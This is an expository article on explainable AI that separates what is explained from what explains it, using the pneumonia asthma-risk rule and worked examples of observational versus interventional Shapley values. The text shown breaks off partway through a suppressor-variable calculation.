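# What Is Being Explained, and by What: Explanandum and Explanans in Explaining Machine Learning Models

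## The two terms and the parts of a prediction system

Philosophers of science divide every explanation into an explanandum, which is the thing to be explained, and an explanans, which is what explains it (plural explananda and explanantia). The distinction matters for machine learning, in which a computer program fits a model to past examples and then applies it to new cases. Someone who wants a medical risk score explained may be asking about the score, the illness or a component of the software. The answer may cite the numbers entered into the program, the state of the patient's body or the records of earlier patients. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for producing such answers. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, trace much of the confusion in the field to papers that leave the explanandum unclear.

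### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a group of research institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, which are models built from many simple adjustable units, gave the most accurate predictions, but the group decided not to use them on real patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The neural networks had surely learned the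 same pattern, and nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. For instance, they might have linked pregnancy to lower risk if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care. The group chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could find the asthma weight and change it.

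Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets. It holds 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.86 per cent) died, and it describes each patient by 46 features, meaning input variables such as age, body temperature and blood tests. They fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

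log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the contribution of a single feature, and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the contribution of a pair of features. The model used ten such pairs. If the terms sum to −2.2, the predicted probability is about 10 per cent. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower the sum to −2.7 and the probability to about 6 per cent. The −0.5 is only an illustration, but the asthma term that Caruana and colleagues found was also negative.

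Suppose a patient with asthma gets a low score from this model and a doctor asks why. If the doctor is asking about the score itself, the formula fully explains it. The asthma term is negative, and anyone can read off the other terms and add them up.

The doctor may instead want to know why the asthma patients in the records died less often. The formula cannot explain this, because none of the 46 features shows whether a patient went to intensive care. Physicians offered intensive care as the explanation, but it is somewhat less certain than the 2015 paper suggests. In Caruana's abstract for a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the physicians consider the rule and call it "probably" a true pattern in the data. Slides by Caruana (2017) add another cause, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 2015 paper does not measure how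 much either cause contributed.

A doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen to this patient without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues say the risk for asthmatics is "much higher" outside hospital, so the patient belongs in hospital despite the low score. The model cannot estimate that risk because it learned from patients who had mostly received the care, and no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to collect better data.

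All three answers are compatible, but confusing them is dangerous. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists, among the errors that explanation methods invite, inferring causes in the world from a correct account of what drives a model's output. It is true that asthma lowered this score, but it does not follow that asthma protects people with pneumonia. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes the trained model's approximation of some phenomenon from the explanation's approximation of the model. An explanation can therefore reproduce the pneumonia model exactly and still omit intensive care.

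### Laws, causes and contrasts

The usual definitions of the two terms go back to Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The explanandum is the sentence that describes a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for the phenomenon. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel let "explanandum" refer to either the sentence or the phenomenon. Writers on machine learning mostly use it for the phenomenon, such as a prediction or a death rate.

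One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then rises fast. The explanans contains particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, the hot water) and general laws (both materials expand when they warm up, mercury much more than glass, and glass conducts heat slowly). The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury. From the conditions and the laws together one can deduce what the column will do. This is the deductive-nomological model of explanation, "nomological" meaning that it involves laws. It sets four requirements:

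- the explanandum follows logically from the explanans;
- the explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them;
- observation or experiment could in principle test the explanans;
- the sentences in the explanans are true.

On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome when we produce the argument. Still, not every good predictor is an explanation. The pneumonia model predicts deaths well, but "asthma lowers risk" is not a law, because it held only while hospitals treated asthmatics in a particular way.

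The model faced counterexamples in which a deduction is sound but explains nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Woodward (2022) notes that Hempel himself discussed this example in 1965. A deduction also remains valid when irrelevant premises are added. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, mention that the conclusion of the flagpole argument still follows if one adds remarks about the weather. In Wesley Salmon's well-known example, a man explains his failure to become pregnant by the birth control pills he takes.

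Salmon's first remedy was to ask whether the explanans makes a statistical difference to the explanandum. Critics objected that a statistical difference need not be a causal one, and causal accounts became dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out Woodward's version, in which C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. An intervention is an experimental manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only through C. An explanation must therefore tell us how the explanandum would have differed if the explanans had been different, which is why Woodward describes explanatory relations as ones that people could in principle use for manipulation and control. This account resolves the old puzzles. The flagpole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the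 reverse, because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while shining a lamp on the shadow's tip leaves the pole's height unchanged. The pills don't explain why the man isn't pregnant, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

Freiesleben and König call the relation between explanans and explanandum the explanatory link. Causal links now get most of the attention, but interventionists can accept that there are others, and some still defend derivation as a link in machine learning. Schuster and Boge discuss a proposal by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that treats the configuration of a neural network as the law and the input as the particular condition, so that the prediction follows by deduction. Schuster and Boge are sceptical that a network can stand in for a law, and some philosophers doubt that the products of XAI methods are explanations at all. Even if the proposal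 is right, one deduces the model's output, and could do so even if all the model's predictions were wrong.

Why-questions usually also carry a contrast, often unstated. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, borrows the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on Adam, a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on the apple, a good answer is that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet. In the pneumonia example, the asthma term explains why the predicted risk is 6 per cent rather than the 10 per cent that an otherwise identical patient without asthma would get. The model's training on records of asthmatics in intensive care explains why the risk is 6 per cent rather than the much higher figure a physician would have expected. The explanandum is the same number both times, but changing the contrast moves the explanans from the patient's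 inputs to the training data.

Psychologists have found that people usually understand why-questions in this contrastive way, though Räz denies that every explanation needs a contrast. If a model is simple enough, a description of the whole function explains why a person got a certain prediction, whatever alternative the person had in mind. He also warns that a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. Someone who asks which change of input would have reversed a decision takes the model for granted. The better question may be why anyone used this model and not another, a question the pneumonia group faced in the 1990s.

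### From the patient to the prediction

Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning at issue in the pneumonia case, fits a model to examples with known outcomes. A prediction then passes through a fixed series of stages:

real object → predictors X → model inputs X_in → internal units → prediction Ŷ

The real object is a patient, or in other applications a loan applicant, a photograph or a sentence. The predictors X are properties of that object, such as the patient's actual heart rate, that one can use to predict something about it. Somebody records these properties and codes them as numbers, and the numbers that enter the model are the model inputs, X_in.

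X and X_in can differ widely. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, because the records use 0 when staff did not measure the rate or assumed it was normal. A patient whose heart beats 72 times a minute can therefore have X = 72 and X_in = 0. Someone can also change X_in without changing the patient's heart rate.

The model computes a series of intermediate values from X_in. In a neural network, these are the outputs of internal units, often called neurons, each of which combines the values it receives from earlier units. In the simpler additive pneumonia model, the nearest equivalent is the height of each curve. The last step produces the prediction, written Ŷ and pronounced "Y-hat", which in the pneumonia model is a probability of death.

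The target Y is the real-world quantity the model is meant to predict, in this case whether the patient dies. Ŷ may differ from Y, and nobody knows Y yet for a new patient. The training data D consist of past cases, each with its inputs and known outcome. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's errors on D, measured by a "loss function", are small. Researchers then test the model on cases they held back from training. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

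Y is easy to misdescribe. The hospital records show whether patients died or survived after whatever treatment the hospital gave, but the admission decision depends on whether a patient would survive if sent home. A model that estimated the recorded risk perfectly would still give asthmatics a low score, so measuring accuracy on the held-back patients could not have exposed the problem.

### Observing and intervening

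The gap between the two versions of Y is an instance of the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Some invented figures make it concrete. Imagine 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma. Of these, 900 go to intensive care and 36 of them die, while 100 receive ordinary care and 20 of them die. In all 56 die, so that

P(death | asthma) = 0.056.

If 11 per cent of other pneumonia patients die, asthma is associated with a lower death rate. Anyone who looks through the records will find this association, and so will a learning algorithm.

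Now suppose that the hospital puts all 1,000 on ordinary care. If the 900 are otherwise like the 100, one in five of them will die as well:

P(death | asthma, do(care = ordinary)) = 0.20.

do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, whereas a plain condition such as "asthma" picks out the cases that already have the property. The 20 per cent figure depends on the "if". Doctors may well have kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, in which case the true figure would be higher. A randomized trial would remove that doubt, because chance rather than a doctor's judgement would decide who gets which care.

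Interventions on a model take very little effort by comparison. To carry out do(X_in = x), one sets the input to x, leaves the others alone and runs the program again. Changing the asthma input from 1 to 0 raises the pneumonia score. This shows, without a trial or patients, that the input causally affects Ŷ, but it doesn't show what asthma does to people.

Even true claims about Ŷ can be hard to interpret. Freiesleben and König complain that many XAI methods probe a model with inputs unlike anything in its training data, where models that fit the data equally well give different predictions. For example, the pneumonia data contain no recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the model has learned nothing about that range. The program will still return a score for the patient's real rate of 72. That score shows how the program behaves there, but it is hard to say what anyone should conclude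 from it.

### Three explananda and four kinds of explanans

In Freiesleben and König's scheme, an XAI method aims to explain the prediction Ŷ, the target Y or an element inside the model. The explanation is given in terms of the model inputs X_in, the predictors X, the training data D (or some portion of them) or elements inside the model. This makes twelve pairings, and the link in each can be either an association or a cause. Freiesleben and König consider causal explanations more desirable but harder to establish. Not all of the pairings are of interest, and the table describes the more important ones in ordinary words.

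| Explanandum | Explanans | Link | Question in ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ | X_in | causal | Would the score have been different if we had entered another value? |
| Ŷ | X | associational | Do people with this property tend to get higher scores, whether or not the model reads the property? |
| Ŷ | X | causal | If this person changed something about themselves, would the score change? |
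| Y | X | associational | Do people with this property have the outcome more often? |
| Y | X | causal | If this person changed something about themselves, would the outcome change? |
| Ŷ | D | causal | Which past cases, if we had left them out of the training, would have altered this prediction? |
| Internal unit | X_in | associational or causal | What kinds of input make this unit respond? |
| Ŷ | Internal units | causal | Which steps inside the model produced this output? |

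A single method can fit more than one row. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among features, fit the first row or the second depending on how one computes them. Freiesleben and König suspect that many disputes over such technical choices are really disputes about the explanandum.

They present their lists as examples, and other items belong on them. Räz, who also sorts kinds of interpretability by explanandum and explanans, includes the procedure that fits the model and general facts about models, such as why large neural networks do well on new data. The lists also leave out the explanans in the asthma case. Intensive care explains the low death rate, but it is neither a model input nor one of the predictors the model uses, so someone who looked only among the parts of the system would not find it.

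Usage also varies. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanation methods, uses "explanans" only for a method's output, such as a heat map that highlights regions of a photograph. In Freiesleben and König's sense, the explanans is the set of highlighted pixels, and the heat map is a report about them.

Freiesleben and König hold that the purpose of an explanation determines its explanandum, and therefore which row to choose. Because XAI has no agreed definition of explanation, they argue, only a purpose connects a technique with anything outside the mathematics. People have different purposes, such as auditing a model, debugging it, learning about the phenomenon behind it, contesting a decision or finding out how to get a better one. The purpose also determines how to test whether a technique succeeds. A method for finding faults should help developers find faults, and a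 method for learning about the world should recover known facts in a simulation.

*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) uses a stroke-prediction model as an example. A physician who disagrees with the model wants to know which features it relied on, and so asks how the inputs X are related to the prediction Ŷ. An insurer worried about customers gaming the system asks how Ŷ responds when somebody alters the features. A scientist looking for unknown risk factors asks how X is associated with the actual outcome Y. A patient who hopes to avoid a stroke needs to know which changes in X would change Y. The physician and the insurer are doing model audit, which studies a model for its own sake. The scientist is doing scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the phenomenon behind the data. Freiesleben adds that a mistake about the explanandum is worse than a poor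 choice of explanans, because a good explanans for one explanandum may not explain another at all. For example, a patient who acted on the answer to the insurer's question might lower the predicted risk of stroke without lowering the actual risk.

The purpose of an explanation also narrows what belongs in the explanans. Freiesleben and König point out that advice on how to obtain a better decision should leave out a person's age, because nobody can reduce it, while someone who wants to contest the decision may care most about age.

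The argument works best for purposes as definite as these. Many XAI papers give "trust" and "understanding" as their aims, but these don't determine which row of the table applies, and Freiesleben and König criticise the papers for this. A definite purpose may also need more than one row. To find out whether a model was safe to use on patients, the pneumonia group had to compare the reason for the low score with the reason for the low death rate. They therefore had to explain both Ŷ and Y, although the question seems to be about the model alone.

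## A feature the model never uses: Shapley values for mortality, loan and leukaemia models

Shapley values divide a prediction among features. They are attributions, meaning numbers for how much each factor contributed to an output. Researchers compute them in two main ways. One always gives zero to a feature the model never uses, while the other may give that feature a large share of the prediction.

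### Dividing a prediction among features

Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be what a group S of members would earn without the others. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and note how much the earnings rise when member i joins. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average rise over all possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

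The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. n is the number of members, |S| is the size of S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

This is the only formula that has all the properties listed in *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). The values add up to the whole team's earnings minus those of the empty group. Members who add the same amount to every group get the same value, and a member who never adds anything gets zero. If the team plays two games, each member's value for the two combined is the sum of their values for each game.

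Averaging over groups also detects contributions that removing one input at a time would miss. Suppose a model raises an alarm when either of two tests is positive, and both are positive. Removing either test alone changes nothing, so that method would give both tests zero. If a missing test counts as negative, each test has a Shapley value of one half.

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned the idea into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method and software package. The features take the place of the team members, and the prediction Ŷ that of the earnings. The Shapley values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

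A team can work with a member missing, but a model with 46 inputs cannot run on 45. To compute v(S), one must therefore decide what to do about the features outside S. There are two main options:

- The **observational expectation**, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], is the average prediction over cases that have the values x_S.
- The **interventional expectation**, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], is the average prediction over all cases after somebody has overwritten the inputs in S with x_S.

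Many papers call the observational and interventional expectations "conditional" and "marginal". In the pneumonia data, the observational expectation for asthma is the average score of the patients with asthma. The interventional expectation is the average score the model gives when the asthma input is set to 1 in every patient's record. If the asthmatics were younger than the other patients, their youth would affect the observational average but not the interventional one. The two are equal when the features are independent.

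### Two inputs that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the disagreement with a very small model. It has two binary inputs and simply returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features are always equal, and half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the case (1, 1) the expectations are:

| Known features | Observational | Interventional |
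|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Anyone who observes that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1 as well, and so expects a prediction of 1. If somebody merely sets the second input to 1, the first is still 0 half of the time. There are two orders in which the features can join, so the values for x₂ are

observational: φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

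interventional: φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

The feature x₁ has a Shapley value of ¼ under the observational method and ½ under the interventional one. Under each method, the two features' values add up to ½, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of ½.

The observational result is consistent with the rule that a member who adds nothing gets zero, because the rule applies to the value function v, not the model f. Knowing x₂ changes the expected prediction even though the model ignores x₂.

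Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional answer by separating the features of the real object, X, from the model inputs, X_in. Normally X_in is a copy of X, so correlated features produce correlated inputs. Setting one input by hand breaks its correlation with the others, which stay correlated among themselves. Strictly, the intervention is do(X_in,S = x_S). The calculation does not require knowing how the real features affect each other, because it relies only on the inputs causing the output.

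This argument is sound for anyone who wants a causal explanation of Ŷ in terms of X_in, but it does not show that there is anything wrong with asking how Ŷ is associated with X.

The argument did change how people regard the software. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational expectation, but their program used the interventional one as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional expectation had been the right choice from the start, and warned other researchers against "improving" the approximation. Gnasso reports in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the interventional expectation by default.

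Janzing and colleagues' experiments are less persuasive. In one, they repeatedly picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from its mean, and the interventional values came much closer to it over 1,000 runs. But this product is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment measures how far apart the two kinds of value are and cannot show which is right.

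### Correlated features in a linear model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine what happens as the correlation between features grows. They use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and explain its prediction of 6 for the case (1, 1, 1). Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The features x₂ and x₃ have correlation r, and x₁ is independent of both.

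The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, whatever r is. Observationally, x₁ still gets 1. To find the other two values, leave x₁ aside. With neither feature known, the expected prediction is 0. Someone who knows that x₂ = 1 expects x₃ to be r, so v({2}) = 2 + 3r. In the same way v({3}) = 3 + 2r, and with both known the prediction is 5. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₂ = ½(2 + 3r) + ½(5 − 3 − 2r) = 2 + r/2

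φ₃ = ½(3 + 2r) + ½(5 − 2 − 3r) = 3 − r/2.

At r = 0.8 the values are 2.4 and 2.6, and as r approaches 1 both approach 2.5. The correlation moves credit from the feature with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight without changing the total.

Nothing in this reasoning requires the smaller weight to be above zero. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for two features with weights β₁ and β₂, again with mean 0 and variance 1:

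φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (r/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model doesn't use x₁, then β₁ = 0 and φ₁ = (r/2)β₂x₁, so an unused feature gets more credit the more strongly it correlates with a used one.

### Deaths, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They fitted a linear model to data on 25,535 people from a large American health survey to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

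The interventional value of BMI was zero for everyone. When Chen and colleagues included BMI among the features to be explained observationally, it got a clear share of the credit, and the shares of the other features shrank. An observational explanation therefore depends on which variables the analyst lists, including any that aren't in the model. This can be useful when a bank removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps features that stand in for it. Observational values can reveal the connection, although Chen and colleagues note that simply checking correlations would too.

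The interventional values can also be misread. In this model, a larger waist and a higher systolic blood pressure both lowered the predicted risk of death. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, this is true of Ŷ but should not be taken as health advice.

Gnasso measures the disagreement for whole populations instead of single predictions. His simulated model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The variance of the predictions is 5, and Gnasso divides it among the features:

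| Feature | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.72 | 4 |
| x₂ (unused) | 1.28 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |

In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the observational importance of x₂ was statistically significant every time. Its interventional importance was significant by the same test in 5 per cent of the datasets, about the rate expected by chance. Gnasso concludes that the two calculations estimate different quantities. The observational one is also harder to estimate when features are nearly duplicates. At a correlation of 0.9, its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

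In their second study, Chen and colleagues imagined people who had been refused a loan and wanted to know what to change. They fitted a logistic regression to records from LendingClub, an online lending company, to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

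The result is close to a mathematical certainty, because in a logistic regression, replacing one input with its mean changes the log odds by exactly that feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is its interventional value. The study illustrates that interventional values are useful for predicting how Ŷ responds to a change in X_in, but it does not show what would happen if an applicant changed something in real life.

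The third study concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Biologists often want to know which genes determine whether a drug works, and have little interest in any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients and chose 40 of the genes at random. They created an artificial drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some random noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They then fitted a Lasso, a kind of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any correlated group. Ranking genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional Shapley values, and both did better than chance.

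Observational values helped because the Lasso had sometimes kept the wrong member of a correlated group, and spreading credit over the group gave some to the gene that mattered. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by changing the model. They fitted an Elastic Net, a linear regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, to the same data. Its interventional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's interventional values had. It also took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

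The Elastic Net result complicates the choice between the two kinds of value. The interventional values correctly described the Lasso, but the Lasso had left out some of the genes. Switching to the Elastic Net changed the prediction being explained while keeping the same method of explanation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right calculation depends on what the explanation is for. They recommend interventional values for an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan, because that explanation needs to be "true to the model". A biologist needs an explanation that is "true to the data", for which observational values may be better.

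### Inputs that no real case could have

Critics of interventional values object that the calculation runs the model on impossible cases. In Janzing and colleagues' example, setting x₂ to 1 produces the pair (0, 1) half the time, but this pair never occurs. Rozenfeld imagines a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Computing interventional values would require running the model on licensed drivers under 16.

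Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem and show that it can produce wrong answers. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that identified these unusual cases without error. A good explanation of why a case is unusual should give the five largest values to the five odd features. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the unusual cases when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixed features from different cases, which created many new oddities and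 distorted the averages.

Defenders can reply that a model is a function and has an output for these inputs too. A developer who wants to know how a program handles faulty data has good reason to test it on some. Freiesleben and König accept this for debugging and robustness checks, but think that most people who ask for explanations care about cases the model is fit to handle. Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that one can often reduce, and thinks observational values have a deeper fault. He shows that with two correlated features, they equal the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that x₁ causes x₂ and that x₂ causes x₁. Both assumptions may be false. His criticism is fair if someone interprets observational values causally, but weaker if they only wanted an association.

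The practical problem can be severe, as Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, demonstrates. Let x₁ have a normal distribution around 0, and let x₂ be 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is x₁ for negative values and 2x₁ for positive ones. A programmer could write this as the formula x₁ + x₁x₂. A decision tree that checks x₂ first and then x₁ could produce the same predictions, but it would behave differently for impossible pairs such as x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1. For the possible case x₁ = −2, x₂ = 0, both programs predict −2, and the average prediction is 0.40. The Shapley values are:

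| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, formula | −2.70 | +0.30 |
| Interventional, tree | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Observational, either program | −1.80 | −0.60 |

The two programs agree on every case that can occur, but under the interventional method x₂ raises the prediction of one and lowers that of the other. A developer comparing the programs can learn something real about them from this difference, but the sign of x₂'s contribution is of no use to a person who received the prediction of −2.

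Somebody could exploit this freedom to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for relying on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The observational values were similar for both networks. An auditor who looked only at interventional values would have approved a network that treated almost everybody as before. The observational values show that predictions vary with sex, which may be what an auditor cares about most, although they do not prove that sex causes the predictions.

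Several researchers have looked for a compromise, including Blöbaum and Minorics, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the interventional calculation but averages only over realistic inputs, so someone must decide which inputs count as realistic.

Rozenfeld instead computed Shapley values separately for each age, using about 680,000 French motor insurance records. Insurers give each driver a score that starts at 100 and can fall to 50, and young drivers rarely have a low score because it takes years to earn one. An ordinary interventional calculation nevertheless gives many 18-year-olds a score of 50. To work out a value for age itself, Rozenfeld assumed that age influences the score and not the reverse. Compared with the ordinary method, the values for age and the score changed considerably and the others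 hardly at all. For instance, age no longer had the negative contribution that the ordinary method had given it for drivers between 30 and 40. Nobody knows the correct values for these data, so the comparison cannot establish that the new ones are better.

### Whether "true to the data" means true to the outcome

Observational values reflect the data about X and describe how Ŷ is associated with X. The phrase "true to the data" suggests that they also explain what happens in the world, but their definition does not support this. Since Ŷ = f(X), the expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] is the average prediction for cases with the values x_S, and the target Y does not appear in it. In the earlier example, where f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, suppose that Y is the result of a coin toss unrelated to either feature. The model is now useless for predicting Y, but the observational value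 of x₂ is still ¼.

They also describe Y if the model is good enough. Frye and colleagues prove that when the model's predictions equal the true probabilities, the observational expectation equals the true probability of the outcome given x_S:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = P(Y = 1 | X_S = x_S)

They tested this on a survey of drug use, with a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed more closely with the original model's observational values than with its interventional values.

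The condition is demanding, and we cannot tell from the attributions whether a model meets it. It is even harder to meet for features outside the model. Suppose the mortality model gave the exact probability of death for every combination of age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational value of BMI would still reflect only what we can infer from BMI about those four features, and would leave out any further relation between BMI and death.

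Even a perfect model would yield only associations between X and Y, such as the one between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records. In the leukaemia study, Chen and colleagues knew that 40 genes caused the drug response because they had programmed the response themselves. In a real laboratory, though, a gene that affects the response and a gene that is merely active at the same time could get nearly equal observational Shapley values. A biologist could use the ranking to choose which genes to study, but would still have to test whether they affect the response.

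### Causes among the predictors

Someone may also want to know how changing the real object would change the prediction. Neither kind of value answers this in general, because changing one real feature can change others. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) therefore reject the separation between real features and model inputs and intervene on X itself.

Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. For two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, the interventional Shapley values are the same and give all the credit to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for the autumn day and warm for the winter day. Because season influences temperature, Heskes and colleagues give it part of the credit for its indirect effect on the prediction.

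Computing causal Shapley values requires knowing which features cause which. If the ignored feature were an effect of the used one instead of its cause, the correlations, and with them the observational values, could be exactly the same, but the ignored feature's causal Shapley value would be zero. Heskes and colleagues consider the usual interventional values counterintuitive because they leave out root causes such as genetic markers. This contradicts Janzing and colleagues less than it appears to, because the two groups intervene on different variables. Both explain Ŷ, but Janzing and colleagues change X_in, while Heskes and colleagues change X.

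*RelShap* (2026) uses a more modest kind of knowledge, namely that one column determines another, as happens in many databases. For example, a postcode may determine a city, but not the reverse. For a linear model with one such pair of features, respecting this dependency moves half of the determined feature's credit to the feature that determines it.

### Choosing between the two in practice

Recent work tends to match the calculation to the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to such methods, recommends interventional values for debugging and for finding out how a model works, and observational values for measuring how informative a feature is in the observed population. Chen and colleagues took a similar position in 2020, but some researchers, including Rozenfeld, still think one of the calculations is mistaken.

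It is less clear that the choice helps people who make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and health, and decided whether each case was a risk. They always saw the model's score, and sometimes an explanation as well. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions reliably made their decisions more accurate.

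Observational Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent compared with no explanation. Interventional values raised them by 11 per cent, which could be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may lead analysts to rely too much on a model. The results may have been poor partly because the analysts had to judge Y, whether a transaction was really fraudulent, while all eight explanations were about Ŷ, the model's output.

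## A feature the model needs that is unrelated to the target

In the mortality study, body mass index received credit although the model never used it. Conversely, an accurate model can depend heavily on a measurement that is useless by itself for predicting the target. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another measurement. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common among young and old people. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model predicts better when it can interpret a reading in light of the patient's age.

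### Subtracting a disturbance

Suppose that a signal z and a disturbance d are independent, and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is the signal, so Y = z. One instrument records the signal and the disturbance together, and another records only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, and its prediction, Ŷ = x₁ − x₂ = z, is always right. With x₁ alone, the best prediction is x₁/2, and the mean squared error is ½. With x₂ alone, the best prediction is always 0, and the mean squared error is 1.

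When z = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values must add up to 2. Each interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which gives 5 for x₁ and −3 for x₂.

To find the observational values, note that someone who knows only that x₁ = 5 expects a prediction of 2.5, because the signal and the disturbance contribute equally to x₁. Someone who knows only x₂ expects 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

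φ₁ = ½(2.5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.25

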